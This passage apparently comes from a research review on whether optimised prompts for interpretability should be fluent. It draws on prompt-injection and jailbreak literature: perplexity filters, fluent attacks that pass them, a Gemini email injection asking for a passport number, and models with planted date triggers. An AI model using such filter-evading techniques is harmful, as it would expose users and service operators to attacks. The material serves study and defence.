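A filter has to score every incoming prompt, so its reference model should need little computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that using the chatbot itself may add no computation, because it already calculates the token probabilities. This also makes attacks require more computation, since the attacker has to run the chatbot on every candidate prompt. Boreiko and colleagues regard that kind of protection as mere obscurity and count this as a further reason to prefer token-pair counts.

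The reference model also has to suit the users' languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a detector that identifies machine-written text by shuffling it and measuring its perplexity. Replacing the detector's usual reference model, GPT-Neo, with GPT-2 made it less accurate on multilingual text and on text altered to evade detection, and raised the overall false-positive rate by about six percentage points. A prompt filter does a different job, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but GPT-2's weakness outside English is relevant to both.

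For feature visualisation, the model's speed matters less than whether its scores match a reader's judgement. This favours larger models, which gave Thompson and colleagues more understandable prompts, but EPO requires a shared tokeniser, which limits the choice of model.

Secrecy can also help a filter. Jain and colleagues argue that defenders should focus on attackers who cannot see the detection model, since commercial services keep such details private. An interpretability researcher doesn't need secrecy, but could still score the finished prompts with a second model that the search never used. If only the model used in the search assigns a prompt high probability, the search may have exploited that model's quirks. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their fluency scores depend on the model that computes them.

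### Do the reasons for fluency carry over?

Thompson and colleagues expected fluent search to be useful for both purposes. They suggested that EPO could help red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, by producing prompts that get past perplexity filters. They also described making a model predict a chosen word as an easier version of the attacker's task of making it produce a chosen sequence.

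Cardoso and colleagues doubt that the reasons for wanting fluent attacks apply to feature visualisation. Attackers usually want fluency to pass filters and stay close to ordinary text, but a visualisation prompt has no filter to pass. They also argue that an attack can work in several ways, such as suppressing refusal or diverting the chatbot's attention, whereas a search for a latent has an explicit internal target.

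People also want low-perplexity text for reasons other than passing a filter. Alon and Kamfonas mention a 2020 attack on grammar-analysis models that used low GPT-2 perplexity to make its examples look like something a person might write, so researchers wanted natural-looking text before anyone proposed a perplexity filter against GCG. An interpretability researcher may want it too, to make the prompt easier to read or to learn how a feature behaves on realistic input.

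Filters can also matter to an interpretability researcher who wants to predict how a model will behave in use. Graham and colleagues prefer fluent prompts partly because such prompts are harder to detect. If a perplexity filter will screen the released model's inputs, the model should never receive a prompt that the filter rejects. ContextBench's upper limit of 9 nats would then be too high for any service with a filter as strict as those from 2023. A researcher who only wants to know what a latent responds to doesn't have this reason to match the filter's threshold.

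The argument about naming the target directly works for SAE latents but not for every task in this literature. The "dog" experiment, ContextBench's stories and its searches for planted triggers all target the model's output, which a prompt can influence in many ways. Like attacks, these tasks don't specify the mechanism, so Cardoso and colleagues' argument gives no reason to drop the fluency penalty for them, even though a fluent prompt can still game the objective.

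## What can be inferred from an optimised prompt that reads well

When a search finds a fluent prompt that strongly activates a neuron or an SAE latent, the prompt's apparent subject may not be what the feature responds to. Research on attacks shows that some optimised text has the perplexity of ordinary writing but changes a model's behaviour in a way that nobody would predict from the words. Low perplexity therefore can't show that a reader has found what causes an activation.

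### How far the argument from attacks goes

An optimised prompt can read well without revealing its effect. A search produced the fluent phrase *Kubrick, "The Shining*, which helped GPT-2 classify film reviews without asking for a classification. Many fluent attacks don't show this, because a careful reader can see what they are meant to do. Examples include a role-play jailbreak and an email that tells Gemini to send a passport number, both of which pass a perplexity filter.

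The conclusion holds even without this evidence, because the calculation of perplexity doesn't involve the feature under study. If a sentence activates one latent because of its subject and another because of its third word, its perplexity is the same in both cases. Attacks and optimised prompts are evidence that the problem arises in practice.

Fluent prompts might still lead to correct interpretations more often than gibberish does. The ADAPT study's ratings showed no significant benefit from a fluency penalty, but they don't settle the question because they covered only one penalty, which may have been weak.

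A fluency penalty can also introduce a subject unrelated to the feature. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "chart". In a random string, the reference model might give this word a probability of one in 50,000, a surprisal of 10.8 nats. After "The nurse checked the", the probability might be one in ten, or 2.3 nats. In a 12-token prompt, this lowers the average surprisal by 0.7 nats, which is worth about 3.5 units of activation if the penalty's weight is 5. The search therefore favours text about a hospital, and a reader will probably conclude that the latent responds to hospitals.

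The original argument for optimising an input was that doing so separates the cause of an activation from whatever usually appears alongside that cause. A fluency penalty partly undoes this separation because it favours probable text, and the cause is more probable when the words that usually accompany it are present.

### Does a fixed target settle the cause?

Cardoso and colleagues note that a search for a latent, unlike an attack, has an explicit internal target. Someone who studies a latent therefore already knows which part of the model the words act on, while someone who studies an attack has to find this out. Both still have to find out which words matter.

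They also point out that an optimised prompt causes the activation, whereas an explanation based on a dataset may reflect a coincidence in that dataset. But a passage from a dataset also causes the activation when the model processes it, and in both cases the researcher still has to find out which part of the text was necessary.

One of the frontiers that Thompson and colleagues published shows how this can go wrong. These are some of the prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B:

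| Prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." | 25 | −0.11 |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" | 29 | 2.27 |
| "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 38 | 2.66 |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m" | 62 | 3.02 |
| "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 1,559 | 4.59 |

Someone who saw only the second prompt would probably say the neuron responds to fans' opinions about a contest. But the first prompt expresses the same opinion and doesn't activate the neuron at all. The second prompt differs only in ending with an "m" instead of a full stop. All six prompts on this frontier with an activation above 2 end in "m".

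The other words matter too, since the activation doubles between the second prompt and the last while the "m" stays in place. The prompts also come from a single run, so they may share the "m" only because the search kept copying it. Putting "m" after unrelated sentences would test its effect. The example still shows that a fluent prompt and a precisely specified target don't guarantee a correct interpretation.

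### Gibberish that carries meaning

If a low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a reading is right, a high one might still mean that there is nothing to read. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can use text that looks like noise to people. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted exclamation marks, and then replaced tokens one at a time, much as GCG does, to make two small chatbots more likely to reconstruct the original. They gave the resulting strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked ordinary questions about the content. Some passages described invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. The five models' average accuracy was:

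| Version of the passage | Invented entities | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised gibberish | 80% | 54% |

The optimised strings carried more usable information than the shuffled words did. But they were less alien than they looked, because they kept many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search, the results were much worse. Removing tokens one at a time from the maths strings also showed that Llama 3 8B's internal state depended mostly on tokens from the original problem. A person who ignored the noise could probably use those tokens to recover part of the content too.

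Gibberish can reproduce a prompt's effect more closely than a readable paraphrase does. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used the chatbot Vicuna 7B to generate 100 replies to each of 100 instructions. For each instruction, they then used GCG to find another prompt that made those replies probable, which they called an evil twin. For comparison, GPT-4 read the replies and guessed the instruction.

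One study compared prompts by their KL divergence, which here is the average difference between the log-probabilities that two prompts give to the same reply. GPT-4's guess at the prompt "Describe the star formation process" was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 nats from the original. A garbled string containing "stars" had a divergence of 4.4 nats. Replacing the original with the garbled string therefore changed a typical reply's probability by a factor of about 80, while replacing it with GPT-4's question changed it by a factor of about 12 million.

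When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, its final prompt was closer to the original than the guess was for 92% of the instructions. Adding a fluency penalty removed some of the strange tokens, but the penalised prompts were closer to the original than the unpenalised ones only 30% of the time.

These divergences partly reflect the form of the replies. For the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The guess has the right subject, but it doesn't ask for exactly two ways, so a reply that lists five becomes much more likely. Small differences in wording also add up over a long reply. Even so, two prompts that a reader would call equivalent can have quite different effects on a model, which matters for anyone who uses paraphrases to test a reading.

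### Which tokens do the work

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) later analysed such prompts in six open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its main experiment used 208 cases in which a ten-token optimised prompt made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did.

First, they deleted tokens from each prompt as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never remove the last token. Most adjacent pairs of tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is about as common as pairs in natural text.

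They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. Half of the tokens had no more than 15 replacements that preserved the continuation, but the average was about 303 because some had a great many. Tokens with few replacements tended to carry relevant meaning, such as "Tehran", which could be replaced with "Iran". Tokens with many replacements were mostly fillers. The prompt needed some token in those positions, but it hardly mattered which one.

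Replacing some tokens changed the continuation predictably. In one garbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place.

The researchers also labelled the tokens that looked important. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed about 63% of the time. The tokens they labelled as important had a median of two working replacements, compared with 15 for the rest, so people can partly pick out what matters in gibberish. However, the researchers could see the continuation while labelling, whereas someone studying an unfamiliar latent has only the prompt and an activation value.

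The most important result for fluent prompts is that Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The deleted tokens may still have affected the model's probabilities without changing its top choices. But a person explaining a fluent prompt normally describes the whole sentence, most of which may be unnecessary for producing the continuation.

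### Similar answers through different parts of a model

Two prompts can also produce the same answer while activating different parts of a model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human and machine-generated prompts for recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. They used two small models from Meta, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. On the larger one, the results were:

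| | Human prompts | Machine-generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8% | 46.1% |
| Average perplexity | 400 | 30,300 |

The machine-generated prompts had an advantage because the search optimised them on about 1,000 examples of each kind of fact. Active neurons overlapped more between prompts of the same type (33 to 66 on a scale from 0 to 100) than between prompts of different types (13 to 26). Human prompts that activated similar neurons also tended to give the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was only 0.13 between human and machine-generated prompts.

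This suggests that investigators studying how a model handles ordinary language should be careful with gibberish prompts. Part of the difference may come from vocabulary, since human prompts for the same fact are near-paraphrases that share words, and prompts with similar wording also activated similar neurons. The overlap between types was somewhat higher in the larger model, and the figures may not hold for models many times larger. Rakotonirina and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, found that deletions and replacements affected natural and optimised prompts in similar ways, which suggests a smaller difference between the two.

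### Three reasons for preferring fluent prompts

Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts in ContextBench mainly because they expect them to be more likely to occur in deployment, harder to detect, and more revealing of the model's mechanisms.

If users' text follows the reference model's probabilities, users are by definition more likely to write a prompt with low perplexity than one of the same length with high perplexity. A 12-token prompt at 4 nats per token is about 10²⁶ times as probable as one at 9 nats per token, but its probability is still only about 10⁻²¹. A service that received ten billion 12-token prompts a day would wait around 200 million years, on average, to receive that exact one.

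It is therefore useful to know how often users write something that contains the same cause, but a prompt's perplexity is a poor guide to that. The misspelling "exmaple" raises a prompt's perplexity, but people often type it. One model in ContextBench had a planted response to news from after a certain date, and Graham and colleagues found that a single token was sometimes enough to trigger it. How often users write that token matters more than how fluent the surrounding headline is. Users also include attackers, who can deliberately choose improbable text.

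There is good evidence that perplexity filters miss most readable attacks. This matters to a red team that wants to imitate a careful attacker, but being harder to block doesn't make a prompt a better explanation of what a latent responds to.

For the third, Graham and colleagues cite a computer vision paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), and evidence from images may not carry over to text. ContextBench scores prompts on their activation and cross-entropy, so its main results don't test whether people understand a latent better after reading fluent prompts. The OPT experiments give some support, since natural prompts activated different neurons from gibberish. However, a fluency penalty can add a misleading subject around the real cause of the activation. A single recognisable word stands out in a jumble of fragments, but in a well-formed sentence the topic, tone and grammatical structure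 are also possible explanations.

A direct test would compare people's guesses about a latent after reading fluent prompts with their guesses after reading gibberish of the same activation.

### An interpretability illusion

Readers can also find convincing patterns in natural text that reveal little about a neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set suggests a clear interpretation, but the three sets have nothing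 obvious in common.

This was typical. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random selection. Both found a pattern in the following shares of the sets:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
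| Random selection | 14% |

Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top examples isn't evidence that the model uses the direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to two causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top sentences for any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of the language, so the top sentences differ between datasets. Judging by the 14% figure, annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

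Some meanings did hold more widely. The frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

A fluency penalty may well produce a similar illusion, because it favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, much as choosing a dataset favours certain kinds of text. Prompts optimised for neuron 221 might well be about historical events if the reference model was trained on encyclopaedias, but they might be about briefcases if it was trained on novels. The BERT result may not carry over to SAE latents, which are supposed to have more consistent meanings than BERT's neurons, and the study covered only one old model.

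### Checking a reading

These results suggest several checks, each of which can expose a different mistake:

| Check | What to do | What counts against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Token substitution | Replace each token in turn with several alternatives | A token that the reading doesn't mention accounts for most of the activation |
| Paraphrases | Keep the meaning and change the words | The activation falls sharply |
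| New prompts | Write unrelated texts that fit the reading | Many of them don't activate the feature |
| Near misses | Remove the supposed cause and keep everything else | The activation stays high |
| Several seeds | Repeat the search from different starting prompts | Other runs find strong prompts that don't fit |
| Moderate activations | Read text from several levels of activation | The reading fits only the strongest examples |

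Thompson and colleagues substituted tokens in EPO's prompts. At each position, they tried 32 replacements from the gradient shortlist and recorded how far the activation fell with the worst and the best. If the activation falls a long way even with the best replacement, the exact token probably matters, especially as the shortlist favours tokens that should raise the activation. The important tokens were near the end of the prompt for the layer 2 neuron and earlier for the layer 17 neuron.

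A small fall in activation is harder to interpret because the best replacement may be a synonym, so the researcher should look at which tokens preserve the activation as well as how many do. Replacing one token at a time can also miss causes. If a prompt contains both "i.e." and "example", and either is enough to activate the neuron, neither appears to matter until the researcher replaces both.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a marker for unknown words, which generally changed the output more for evil twins than for ordinary prompts. They concluded that even the garbled tokens were important. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens as replacements and found that many positions could be changed without changing the continuation. Their measure was also less sensitive, since the continuation can stay the same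 while its probability changes.

New prompts are a stronger test than paraphrases because they don't inherit accidental details of the original. Not many are needed, because if only half of the texts that fit an interpretation activated the feature, the chance that ten independently written ones would all activate it is about one in 1,000. GPT-4o's prompts in ContextBench served as such a test. They followed a latent's published description but barely activated the latent.

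Running the search with several seeds matters because a single run can miss the main pattern. If one run in three finds it, five runs will all miss it 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2%. More prompts from the same run are not a substitute for more seeds, since they are often small variations on one another.

Prompts that moderately activate a feature show how much of its behaviour an interpretation covers. For the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, the obvious interpretation holds only above an activation of 5, a limit that cannot be inferred from the strongest prompts.

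Another safeguard, drawn from the BERT study, is to mix in prompts optimised for random directions and have someone interpret all the prompts without knowing which are which. If the prompts for random directions seem just as meaningful, the clarity of a pattern is no reason to trust it.

### A worked case

Consider again the imaginary latent that responds to "chart", and suppose the researcher doesn't know this. The search returns a sentence about a nurse with an activation of 42, against a maximum of 50 in real text. The researcher's first reading is that the latent responds to hospital care. The checks might give these results:

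| Text | Purpose | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse checked the chart before giving the patient another dose. | Original prompt | 42 |
| The nurse read the notes before giving the patient more medicine. | Paraphrase | 3 |
| Before the next dose, the nurse looked at the patient's file. | Paraphrase | 4 |
| After a look at the records, the nurse gave the patient another pill. | Paraphrase | 2 |
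| The surgeon washed her hands and asked for a scalpel. | New prompt | 1 |
| The pilot checked the chart before giving the crew another order. | Near miss | 41 |
| The nurse checked the graph before giving the patient another dose. | Token substitution | 5 |

The paraphrases keep the hospital, but their activation averages 3, about 7% of the original 42. The near miss removes the hospital, and activation falls by only one unit. Replacing "chart" with "graph" lowers activation by 37 units, or 88%. All seven sentences could easily have a perplexity of around 35, so perplexity would not distinguish them.

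The three paraphrases show that something in the original wording matters, but each changed several words at once, so they would not have identified the cause alone. The substitution singles out "chart", and the near miss shows that the word works without the medical setting.

The new reading, that the latent responds to the word "chart", needs the same tests. Suppose the latent's activation is 39 on "The song reached the top of the chart in June" and 43 on "This chart shows sales for each month". The latent would then respond to the word in at least three senses. Suppose also that 170 of 200 passages with activations between 10 and 20 contain "charts" or "charted". The reading should then include related forms of the word, which activate the latent more weakly.

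If the sentence about the pilot had scored 12 instead of 41, neither the word "chart" nor the hospital would be enough alone for a high score, and the most likely reading would be a patient's medical chart. The researcher could test that reading with a sentence about a vet who updates a dog's chart, which keeps the medical sense but leaves out the nurse and the hospital.
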